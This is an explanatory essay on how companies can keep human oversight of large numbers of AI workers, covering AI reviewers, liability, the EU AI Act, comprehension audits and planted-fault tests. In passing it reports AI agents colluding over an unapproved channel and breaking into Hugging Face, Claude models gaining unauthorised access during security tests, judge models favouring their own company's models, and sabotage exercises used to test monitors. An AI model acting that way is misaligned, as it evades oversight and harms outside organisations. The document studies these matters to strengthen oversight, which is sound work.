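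If an AI supervisor already wants what the AI worker wants, the worker doesn't need to bribe it. The supervisor will report only what the worker would have willingly told the owner, so the owner learns almost nothing new. Boeing's authorised representatives were in a milder version of this position, because Boeing paid their salaries while they judged its aircraft.

Training can give AI reviewers a shared interest with the AI workers they check. If a developer rewards a writer and a reviewer together whenever the work passes review, both get more reward when the reviewer doesn't report faults. The developer could instead reward the reviewer for each real fault it finds, and penalise it for false alarms so that it doesn't report everything. Someone independent would then have to decide which faults were real.

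Two AI systems might also cooperate deliberately because they have similar goals, even without a reward. There is little evidence of this in ordinary work, and such cooperation is hard to tell apart from both systems making the same honest mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from their own company. This looks like favouritism, but it would also happen if the judge believed the same wrong answers as the models it was judging. Either way, the supervisor gets no warning of the fault.

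An independent AI reviewer therefore has to meet four conditions. It must not benefit when bad work passes, and it must see the original evidence instead of the worker's account of it. It also needs a source of knowledge that the worker lacks, such as a test somebody else wrote. People must be able to check its reports, including reports that it found no problems. A company can meet most of these conditions with two copies of one model, and it can use models from two developers and still fail all of them.

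### Work that machines check reliably

Some machine checking avoids these problems almost completely. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. At five seconds per line, reading it would take one person about 23,600 hours, or all 100 of the example's supervisors 39 days. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

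The kernel, the core program of the proof assistant Lean, accepts each step of a proof only if it follows from earlier steps under fixed rules. This check uses no training data and doesn't depend on how convincing an argument looks, so the kernel would reject a step that broke a rule even if the step had fooled every language model.

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proof, reports that Lean's official kernel once had a flaw that could have let a false proof through, which its developers fixed within four hours of finding it. Mathematicians therefore ran the proof through several other kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. One of these took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland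 ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, so an AI related to the one that found the proof also helped to verify it. This matters little, because anyone can run the same programs again, and within a day dozens of people had reported building the proof successfully.

None of these programs could check whether the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, so a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would have passed every kernel. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians wrote a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before anyone had a proof. Experts had since examined that statement closely. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

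The release also proved related results whose statements were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that a person has to read to know what the code proves. In two of the new statements, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would have made the statement false. Reading twenty lines carefully enough to notice such a difference requires an expert, but it takes hours instead of years.

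Most work has no short, precise definition of a correct result. Nobody can define fair treatment of a supplier in a formal language such as Lean, for example. But companies can use simple programs to check parts of the work. A program can confirm that each of 50,000 contracts contains a liability limit, and can add up the steel they promise to see whether it exceeds what the company can buy. People still have to choose the rules, and if an AI worker writes them for its own work, the check will probably have the same gaps as the work.

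### Who checks the checker

A company could have a second AI review the first one's reports, and a third review the second's, but the correlations suggest that each extra reviewer would add less than the one before. A person eventually has to check the work, and that takes time in two places.

AI reviewers could report more faults than the supervisors have time to judge. If they found an average of 0.5 problems in each piece of work, as Code Review does in small pull requests, the example company would receive 60,000 findings a day. Judging them all at two minutes each would take 2,000 hours, but the supervisors have only 600. AI workers would have to deal with most findings themselves and bring only disputed ones to a person. This would reduce human oversight, because people currently do much of this judging. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of developers said they had checked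 whether AI comments were valid.

Supervisors can also check the work that the AI reviewers pass. If the reviewers miss 20% of the 6,000 faulty pieces, about 1% of the work they approve is faulty. Supervisors who spent 100 hours reading 300 randomly chosen approved pieces would expect to find about three faults. Finding three would not give them a reliable estimate, since the number of faulty pieces getting through could still be anywhere from about 240 to 3,400 a day. To estimate that number to within about 20%, they would need to find around 100 faults, which means reading some 9,600 pieces. This would take 32 days at 100 hours a day, and they would have to start again whenever the company changed the AI workers or reviewers.

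After those 100 hours, supervisors have 500 left each day. If they also approve the 1% of actions that can't be undone, that takes another 400. The remaining 100 hours would be enough to handle disputes over 3,000 findings, or 5% of those the AI reviewers raise.

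## Resisting the pressure to leave work unreviewed

The hours supervisors spend on review cost money, and most of them go to reading work that turns out to be sound. Sooner or later, a manager will ask whether the company could save money by cutting review. Often it could, even when continued checking would be better for the people its work affects.

### When skipping the check pays

Suppose an AI worker finishes a piece of work for $5. A supervisor paid $45 an hour takes 20 minutes to check it, which costs $15. One piece in 100 contains a serious fault, and the supervisor always finds it. The company then spends $1,500 on checks for every fault it catches, so checking everything pays only if a fault would cost the company more than $1,500.

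Now suppose a fault costs the company $500 and other people $5,000. The table shows the average effect of checking one piece of work.

| | For the company | For everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | $15 | $15 |
| Harm it prevents | $5 | $55 |
| Result | Loss of $10 | Gain of $40 |

A company that produces 120,000 pieces of work a day would save $1.2 million a day by not checking them, and other people would lose $6 million, even if nobody at the company was careless or dishonest.

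Leaving work unreviewed is sometimes best for everyone. If only one piece in 1,000 had a fault, a $15 check would prevent just $5.50 of harm on average, and the money would do more good elsewhere. With these costs, the company would check everything only if more than 3% of the work was faulty, while the public would want it to do so if more than about 0.27% was. Their interests conflict between those two rates, so as AI workers improve, a company will stop checking long before the public would want it to.

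The company might still check its riskiest work. If half of all faults are in the riskiest tenth of the work, finding one there costs $300, which is less than the $500 the company would lose from it. Finding one in the remaining work costs $2,700, so the company would leave that work unreviewed, although each fault in it does $5,500 of damage.

Real supervisors also miss some faults. If they catch 70%, checking everything saves the company money only when a fault costs it more than about $2,140.

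### A model of the growing gap

Catalini and colleagues built an economic model around this conflict. They line up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and compare two costs for each:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / scale of AI

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before mistakes show / human experience

The scale of AI combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, so it can grow quickly. Human experience builds up slowly as people do the work. Companies use AI for a task when it costs less than a person's wage. They check the result when checking costs less than the most they are willing to spend on safety. Each task therefore falls into one of four zones:

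| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The work in the example falls in the runaway risk zone. The company would pay at most $5 per piece for safety, but the check costs $15, so its most profitable choice is to use the AI workers without checking their work.

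Suppose AI is cheaper than people at 40% of tasks, and people can afford to check 50%. If the scale of AI doubles, AI becomes cheaper at 80% of tasks, but people can still afford to check only 50%. Companies then use AI for at least 30% of tasks without being able to afford to check the results. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two percentages the measurability gap.

Some of the unchecked work will depart from what people wanted. The model measures the resulting harm as:

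unpriced harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of AI labour

Alignment here means how far AI workers do what people intended. If 10,000 AI workers are 95% aligned and people verify 30% of their work, the harm equals the labour of 350 AI workers. The companies that cause this harm don't pay for it. The paper calls it a "Trojan Horse" because the bad work passes automatic tests, meets its targets and looks like any other output until something fails.

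The model's formula probably overstates the cost to verify work that people can judge by reading it. The formula counts the whole wait until a mistake shows up, because somebody remains responsible for the outcome. That wait can be milliseconds for a programming mistake, but it may be years for a bad investment. A lawyer can see within half an hour that a contract lacks a liability limit, even if the omission does no harm for years.

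More experienced reviewers can make checking more expensive. An expert who works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour costs 50% more per check. Catalini and colleagues expect these experts to work in fields where failures are expensive, such as healthcare, finance and defence, leaving other fields with less expert review.

The model's proofs are short, and most of its conclusions depend heavily on what it assumes:

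| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| With enough computing power, AI becomes cheaper than people at every task | Derived from the formula for the cost to automate |
| Computing power does not make human checking cheaper | Assumed, unless people invest in better tools for checking |
| Companies that bear only part of the harm check too little | Derived, assuming each company's checking also helps others |
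| As AI takes over tasks, people get less practice | Assumed |
| With less practice, fewer tasks remain affordable to check | Derived from an assumed rule for how people gain and lose experience |
| AI departs further from what people want as the gap widens | Assumed |
| AI reviewers share the blind spots of AI workers | Assumed |

None of the model's quantities come from data, so it cannot predict when the gap will become dangerous or how large the harm will be. The assumption about AI departing from people's wishes is also open to question. An AI that nobody retrains doesn't change just because people stop reading its work, though the problems it faces may. The paper only sketches its analysis of competing companies and leaves the full mathematics for a later version.

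The claim that companies check too little needs far fewer assumptions. In the example, the company bears $500 of every $5,500 in damage, or 9%, so it will skip checks the public would want.

### Where future reviewers would come from

Checking could also become more expensive because fewer people know how to do it. A senior lawyer learns to spot a bad contract partly by drafting hundreds of them as a junior. If AI workers draft the contracts, companies have less reason to hire juniors, and fewer people become senior lawyers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In its simplest form, their rule for experience is:

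yearly change in experience = real practice + simulated practice − share lost each year × experience

Suppose that each year a profession gains 1,000 person-years of practice and loses 5% of its accumulated experience to retirement and forgetting. Its experience settles at 20,000 person-years. If AI takes over 80% of the practice, experience eventually falls to 4,000 person-years, and each check costs five times as much. But the decline takes decades. The profession still has about 13,700 person-years of experience after ten years, so companies that stopped hiring juniors might not notice a shortage until it was hard to reverse. A company that kept training juniors would also risk losing them to competitors that hadn't paid for training.

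Experienced reviewers may help AI replace them, because their corrections can become training data for the next model. One expert who refused to provide corrections would achieve little if others with the same knowledge sold theirs.

Catalini and colleagues cite 2025 research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. Experimental results are mixed on whether the people who remain learn less.

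In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI did not work significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the lowest scores came from people who had delegated the work to the AI. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test. Access to AI raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later.

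How people used AI may explain much of this disagreement. In the second trial, people who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had AI write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Easy access to answers can also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fractions. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems but not for the last three. They did worse on those three than people who had never had help, and skipped more of them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it was cheaper. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, although how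 much they had thought for themselves mattered more than how often they asked. Falling AI prices could therefore leave people with less practice even if no employer tells them to rely on AI.

These experiments mostly tested newly learned skills after a short time. Evidence from experienced professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on a screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, notes that this was not a randomised trial and that changes in the patients or the season could explain the drop.

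In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They found no significant loss of skill. Experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, though the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%. Less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but the improvement did not last.

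None of these studies tested whether people become worse at reviewing AI work after years of not doing such work themselves. That loss of skill would matter most for oversight, and the evidence so far makes it plausible but does not establish it.

The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without autopilot. If the example company's supervisors did this one day in ten, its maximum coverage would fall from 1.5% to 1.35%, which seems a small sacrifice for keeping their skills. Simulated cases could also give juniors some of the practice they would otherwise miss. But Catalini and colleagues note that if people can simulate a task perfectly, AI can learn to do it too.

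### Competition and output targets

A company that wants to check its work may not be able to afford to if its competitors don't check theirs. In the example, a checked piece of work costs $20, made up of $5 for the AI and $15 for the supervisor. An unchecked piece costs $10, made up of $5 for the AI and an average of $5 in losses from faults. If customers can't tell the two apart, the company that skips the checks can charge half as much. Careful companies then have to check less or lose customers.

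Catalini and colleagues extend this argument to countries that care more about staying ahead of their rivals than about safety. This extension holds only if making AI safer slows its progress, which will be true of some safety work but not all. Better tests, for example, might help developers build a model that is both safer and more capable.

Pressure also comes from within companies. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for how much code its engineers merged. A manager can see that number every month, but a monthly report won't show the failures that careful review prevents.

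In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang draw on a panel discussion with people from industry to describe how AI-generated work affects reviewers. Someone who knows little about a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to correct. The drafter used to do about 80% of the total work, but now the reviewer does more than 80%. Some reviewers could not keep up and sometimes had to "let it go".

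Tate and Yang warn that exhausted experts may resign and that their less experienced replacements may trust AI more and approve its work faster. Output would then rise while review got worse, and a manager who watched only output would consider the change a success. A senior manager at a large multinational also told Tate and Yang of a plan to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. These accounts come from a panel discussion, so they show how the pressure works but not how common it is.

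### Why companies might keep checking

Skipping checks is profitable in the example because other people bear most of the damage. Many companies bear far more of the damage themselves. A bank whose AI workers send money to the wrong accounts has to replace that money, and a software company whose product keeps failing loses its customers. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a company that runs more AI workers has more reason to spend on verification, because it is responsible for more failures.

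Customers may pay for checked work too. If the customer bears the $5,000 loss, each unchecked piece costs them an extra $50 on average. A customer who knew this would pay $10 more for a checked one. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete by guaranteeing results and paying for failures, and they think trustworthy records of how AI produced a piece of work will raise its price. This could work well for business software, where the buyer suffers when the product fails, but it would do little for people who aren't customers, such as a job applicant whom an AI worker wrongly rejects.

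Organisations have never reviewed all their work. The US tax agency audits well under 1% of individual returns, and most office emails go out without a second reader. If AI workers make fewer mistakes than the people they replace, leaving the same share of work unreviewed would do less harm.

When an employee's work goes out unreviewed, the employee still knows what it contains and may have noticed something odd while doing it. If an AI worker did the work, there may be no human who has seen it. A company that reviewed 20% of its employees' work and now reviews 20% of its AI workers' output has therefore reduced human oversight.

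The case for leaving companies alone is strongest when faults show up quickly and hurt the company or its customers. When the harm is slow, thinly spread or borne by outsiders, something else has to make up for the company's lack of interest in checking.

### Making companies pay for the damage

The most direct remedy is to make companies liable for harm to others. If the example company had to pay for the full $5,000 of harm, each fault would cost it $5,500, and it would check everything.

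This works only if victims win their claims often enough. The company starts checking only when its expected loss per fault exceeds $1,500. It already loses $500, so victims would have to recover the other $5,000 in more than one case out of five. They may recover it less often than that if they don't know that AI did the work, can't prove what went wrong, or have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If courts raised awards too far to make up for the missing claims, companies would check work even when the checks cost more than the faults.

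Liability would add legal fees and insurance premiums to the cost of AI work. It could also favour large companies. Catalini and colleagues expect that the best human experts may gather in a few firms rich enough to guarantee results, leaving smaller competitors to offer AI work with fewer checks.

Liability gives companies little reason to review AI work if insurers charge them all the same premium, because a careful company then saves nothing. If an insurer gave a discount for human review but accepted a signature as proof, companies would have supervisors sign off on work without reviewing it. Courts could create the same incentive by treating a supervisor's approval as evidence that a company had taken reasonable care. Liability improves oversight more if the premium depends on how many faults a company's reviewers find in test cases where the insurer already knows the faults.

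### A legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies before any harm occurs. It requires developers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk AI system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Developers must also enable those people to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that already have their own safety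 laws, the date is August 2, 2028.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard for high-risk systems, on how developers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

Even when Article 14 applies, it will not cover a lot of AI work. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents are not high-risk under the Act, and that the boundary is often unclear. In a study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. An AI worker that drafts ordinary supply contracts would probably fall outside the rules.

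Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the duties of developers and those of the companies that use their systems. A developer must build oversight measures into a system or specify them for the company using it. That company must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, and must monitor the system, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to implement all the developer's measures. The Act also sets no general minimum for the share of work that people review.

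Proper compliance could cost a company much more than superficial compliance, because companies use agents largely so that people don't have to follow every step. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The example company could pass a checklist by having a stop button, a training course and a list of 100 supervisors, even if it left 98.5% of its work unreviewed. An experiment would have to test whether those supervisors notice serious faults under their normal workload and stop them in time.

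European privacy law already restricts significant decisions made solely by machines. Regulators have said that a company can't escape the restriction by adding a token human review, as the World Economic Forum article notes. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to judge the case. Regulators could interpret Article 14 the same way, but they would need the staff to check more than a company's paperwork.

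### Fixing the number of supervisors

Some professions set numerical limits, which are easier to enforce. California, for example, allows a hospital nurse at most five patients on an ordinary medical or surgical ward and two in intensive care. The closest rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

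A government could similarly require one supervisor for every ten AI workers. The example company would then need 1,000 supervisors instead of 100, and its maximum coverage would rise from 1.5% to 15%. The extra 900 people would cost $243,000 a day, at $45 an hour for six hours of checking each, compared with $600,000 for the AI work itself.

Counting AI workers is less reliable than counting hospital patients, because a company can change what counts as an AI worker. The example company could replace its 10,000 AI workers with 2,000 that each work five times as fast, and it would then need only 200 supervisors for the same amount of work. A ratio based on output would be harder to avoid. At the example's rates, reviewing all the work takes one supervisor for every 36 human-equivalent hours of work a day, and a regulator could require some fraction of that. The company would then have a reason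 to underestimate how long a person would need for each task, so someone independent would have to test its estimates.

A ratio also doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the work carefully. A company could meet it by giving the title of supervisor to employees who already have full-time jobs. It could also hire the required number of people but judge them by how many approvals they give. Requiring two people to confirm each decision can fail similarly if each assumes the other has looked carefully.

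### Limiting output to what people can review

A company could limit its AI workers' output to what its supervisors can review, rather than hire more supervisors. The simplest way is to cap the number of unreviewed pieces of work and pause the AI workers at the cap until people catch up. This doesn't require any government to define an AI worker, and a small team can start right away.

If the example company reviewed all the work, its 100 supervisors could keep up with only 150 AI workers, and the other 9,850 would stand idle. It could run 750 if it decided that reviewing 20% of the work was enough.

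Catalini and colleagues propose a more flexible limit, based on how much harm society will accept:

maximum AI labour = acceptable harm / ((1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share))

Suppose society accepts harm equal to the labour of ten AI workers, and the AI is 95% aligned. A company that verifies half its work could run up to 400 AI workers, and one that verifies 90% could run up to 2,000. These limits reward companies for getting better at checking. But nobody knows how to measure alignment as a percentage, and if the true figure were 90% instead of 95%, both limits should be half as high.

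Any limit that ties AI workers' output to review gives a company a strong reason to review faster. If supervisors spent five minutes on each piece of work instead of 20, the company could produce four times as much and still report reviewing the same share. The limit would then increase the pressure on supervisors that it was meant to relieve. To prevent this, the company would have to count only substantive reviews and let supervisors decide how long each one takes, without penalising them when the AI workers have to wait.

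A company that adopts a limit on its own may also lose business to competitors that don't. It is most likely to keep the limit if customers value checked work or if the law sets the same limit for the whole industry.

### Banning large groups of agents

Davenport wants to go further and outlaw large swarms of agents, because no person or group could follow everything they do. His main evidence is a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In one, the company was testing 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. Then 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davenport also rejects having agents monitor each other, and notes that Google DeepMind researchers who favour this admit that nobody has worked out how to do it.

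A ban would make this kind of joint action harder, but it would do much less to reduce unreviewed work. A thousand separate groups of nine would be legal under a limit of ten agents per group, and they would produce nearly as much for people to check as one group of 10,000.

The ban would also rule out projects whose results are easy to check, such as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. A law could exempt them, but officials would have to decide in advance which results a computer can check.

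Companies could technically comply with a ban by dividing a swarm into small groups that communicate through shared files, or by describing thousands of running copies as one agent. A regulator would need access to their computing records to detect either. A narrower rule might forbid large groups of agents from communicating through channels that people can't inspect or shut down. This would address what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident, but companies could still run thousands of AI workers on separate, ordinary tasks, and they would need some other reason to check that work.

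## Testing whether oversight has been lost

Oversight is lost when the people responsible could no longer find a serious fault and stop it in time, however much of the work they sign off. A company whose supervisors review 1.5% of its AI work has limited oversight, but it may still be in control if they understand how the AI workers draft contracts, would notice within days if the contracts started leaving out the liability limit, and could recall the faulty ones before they did much harm. At another company, a person might approve every contract without being able to do any of this.

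An assessor, such as a regulator, an insurer or a new director, can test whether a company has lost oversight of its AI workers by asking whether a responsible person can explain the work, whether anyone would notice a fault planted as a test, how long real faults go undiscovered, and whether people can stop the work and undo it in time. This order makes sense because people who don't understand the work will miss many of its faults, and they are unlikely to stop work that seems to be going well. The answers can differ within one company, which might oversee its refunds well but have lost track of its software.

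The amount of oversight needed depends on the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies that use AI to do AI research and development (R&D). It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. It also distinguishes the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, staff and tools it could use. A company with 1,000 trained supervisors has plenty of capacity, but it has no oversight if they all spend the day on other jobs.

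### Can a responsible person explain the work?

The assessor can pick some recent work and ask the responsible supervisor what the AI workers did, why they did it that way and what could go wrong. For example, a supervisor who understands the supply contracts should be able to explain, without asking an AI, why payment terms are longer than last year. Written explanations are weaker evidence, because an AI worker can write a fluent account of work that no person has examined.

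A company can report a named owner for every piece of work even if nobody is overseeing it. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to record how researchers divide their time, including how long they spend reviewing what AI has produced. These records would be harder to fake, but they wouldn't measure mental effort. A tired supervisor can look at a contract for half an hour and take in very little.

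Bodkin and colleagues propose a formal version of the conversation, called a comprehension audit, for the companies that build the most advanced AI.

### How a comprehension audit would work

The auditors would ideally come from outside the company and know the field as well as its staff. They would learn how the company works, follow its projects and choose contributions to audit. A contribution is a piece of research or development with its own purpose, such as a change to how the company trains its models. It might involve hundreds of AI agents, but the people who directed them and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it.

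The auditors could carry out only a limited number of audits. They might choose a contribution because it was important or new, or because the records suggested that hardly anyone had read the code. They would also pick some at random to track the failure rate over time. If they found good evidence that people understood a contribution chosen for its apparent risk, they could drop the audit and explain why in writing, but they would have to go ahead with any audit picked at random.

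The auditors would prepare before telling the team about the audit, then hold the meeting too soon afterwards for anyone to cram. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and last up to about 90 minutes. Team members would explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They would also have to say if they had learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

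At least one person would have to be able to answer for each important part, but nobody would have to know everything. The team would need to understand the design, the software and its own decisions thoroughly, and know the results well. It would not have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since often no one in the industry can.

| Grade | When the auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
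| Pass | Somebody can adequately explain every part they examine | At most, optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a less important part, or the person who understood it has left | A deadline for closing the gap |
| Failure | Nobody understands something important, or there are gaps throughout | A pause until the team closes the gap |

The grade depends on how well a team understands its work, not on the quality of the work. In one of the paper's invented examples, a team takes a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes because it knows exactly what it has put off. In another, a team describes its overall design well but fails on a follow-up question.

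After a failure, the team would stop developing the contribution, and the company could not release anything that depended on it, even for internal use. The pause would continue during an appeal. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals would face no disciplinary action.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance of missing them all is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. Bodkin and colleagues call 17 audits a modest budget for three months. The same number is much less likely to find a failure when failures are rarer.

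| Share of contributions that would fail | Chance that 17 audits include a failure | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 25% | 99% | 17 |

If all 17 audits ended in a pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%.

### Objections to comprehension audits

The lower standard for model behaviour mostly prevents teams from failing just because nobody fully understands modern AI models. A team can know exactly how it built and tested a model without knowing why the model gives one answer rather than another. Staff might try to cheat, but short notice makes this harder. Auditors could also press people whose answers sounded rehearsed and compare what they said with records from the time.

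Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues see mandatory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose as a strong remedy. A mandate would also help with competition, since without one, a company that paused after a failure could lose ground to a rival that never tested its staff. Both remedies depend on rules that governments would still have to make.

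Other researchers want to automate AI research completely, with no human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues reply that these researchers themselves consider safety unsolved, so AI review can't yet replace human understanding.

Nobody has reported a pilot of comprehension audits. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would carry out at least 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's. The auditors would grade separately at first, and the pilot would count as a success only if they agreed at least 90% of the time. If they found no gaps in the staff's understanding, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audits were too weak to detect them.

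A team could do well in an audit and still miss a fault that one of several hundred agents introduced, so an assessor needs to test separately whether the team catches such faults.

### Would anyone notice a known fault?

A company can test whether it has lost oversight by planting faults in its normal work. It might remove the liability limit from 20 contracts over a month without warning the supervisors, and keep a list so that it doesn't send out any of the altered contracts.

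Airports already test screeners this way, and many countries require it. Their system, threat image projection, adds a recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that when screeners spot the weapon, the system immediately notifies them that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

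Planted items can improve detection as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people did better in laboratory searches when test items were mixed in with the real task. The paper treats as a separate question whether this also helps people find targets that look different from the test items. A company should not assume that it does, because supervisors who get a lot of practice at spotting missing liability limits may be no better at spotting fraud.

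The tests also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners rated a representative sample of test images and found visual artifacts in 24% of them. A screener who can recognise a test by its artifacts may score well and still miss real weapons.

Chan and colleagues propose a harder test, in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment, insert a security hole or manipulate a result, then measure what share of these attempts the company's oversight catches. The test has to run in a sealed copy of the company's systems, which makes it safer but less realistic. It also doesn't show whether an AI would try any of this without instructions. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a related exercise in which a METR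 researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that such tests focus on automated monitoring rather than on what the people involved understand. An assessor should therefore ask how many planted faults were caught by people and how many by software, and whether the people had their normal workload. A score can also be good because the planted faults were easy or few. If supervisors catch 18 out of 20, their true detection rate could be between about 68% and 99%.

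### How long do real faults go undiscovered?

A record of real faults includes ones that nobody would have thought to plant as a test. Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling AI-generated work and recording whether a person reviewed each piece, what was wrong with it, how serious the fault was and when somebody found it. The assessor should also ask how they found it, because a fault found by a routine check is better evidence of oversight than one found by chance.

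The average time to discover a fault can mislead because it leaves out undiscovered faults. Suppose a company finds 90 faults after two days each, while ten others stay hidden. The company would report an average of two days. If it then searched harder and found the other ten after a year, the average would rise to 38 days, even though its oversight had improved. Checks designed around human mistakes may also be slower to catch AI mistakes.

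Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July 2026. The scan missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that one in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, about seven months after the incident was recorded.

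The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The example company's 100 supervisors would have needed 256 days to review them at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that caught only 80% of such incidents would still have a 41% chance of finding all four.

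A commentary on the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. These delays are worrying, but an assessor should be more suspicious of a company that runs thousands of AI workers and reports no late discoveries.

### Can people stop the work and undo it in time?

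Finding a fault helps only if people can act before the damage becomes permanent. For harm that people can still reverse, oversight works in time if:

time to discover + time to stop and undo < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose a bank can recall a payment within 24 hours of sending it. A company that takes 12 hours to find a mistaken payment and two more to recall it will meet that deadline. If the company takes two days to find the mistake, a fast recall procedure won't help because the deadline has already passed.

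*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company could truthfully describe this as an 18-minute response. If a shared fault affected everything the example company's AI workers produced, they would produce another 14,000 faulty pieces of work in those two and a half hours. The assessor should therefore ask when the last affected copy stopped.

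A drill gives better evidence than a written procedure. The company could pause its AI workers on an ordinary day and restore the previous week's records while the assessor checks whether any copies are still running. The assessor could also ask who last stopped real work and whether they needed permission. A supervisor may have a stop button but hesitate to use it if every idle hour costs the company money.

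Chan and colleagues recommend that companies list what their AI systems may do with each level of human approval, including no approval. An assessor can use this list to identify actions the company can only stop after they have begun. Because the list covers only what the AI workers are allowed to do, the assessor also has to compare it with logs of what they did.

### What AI companies' own figures show

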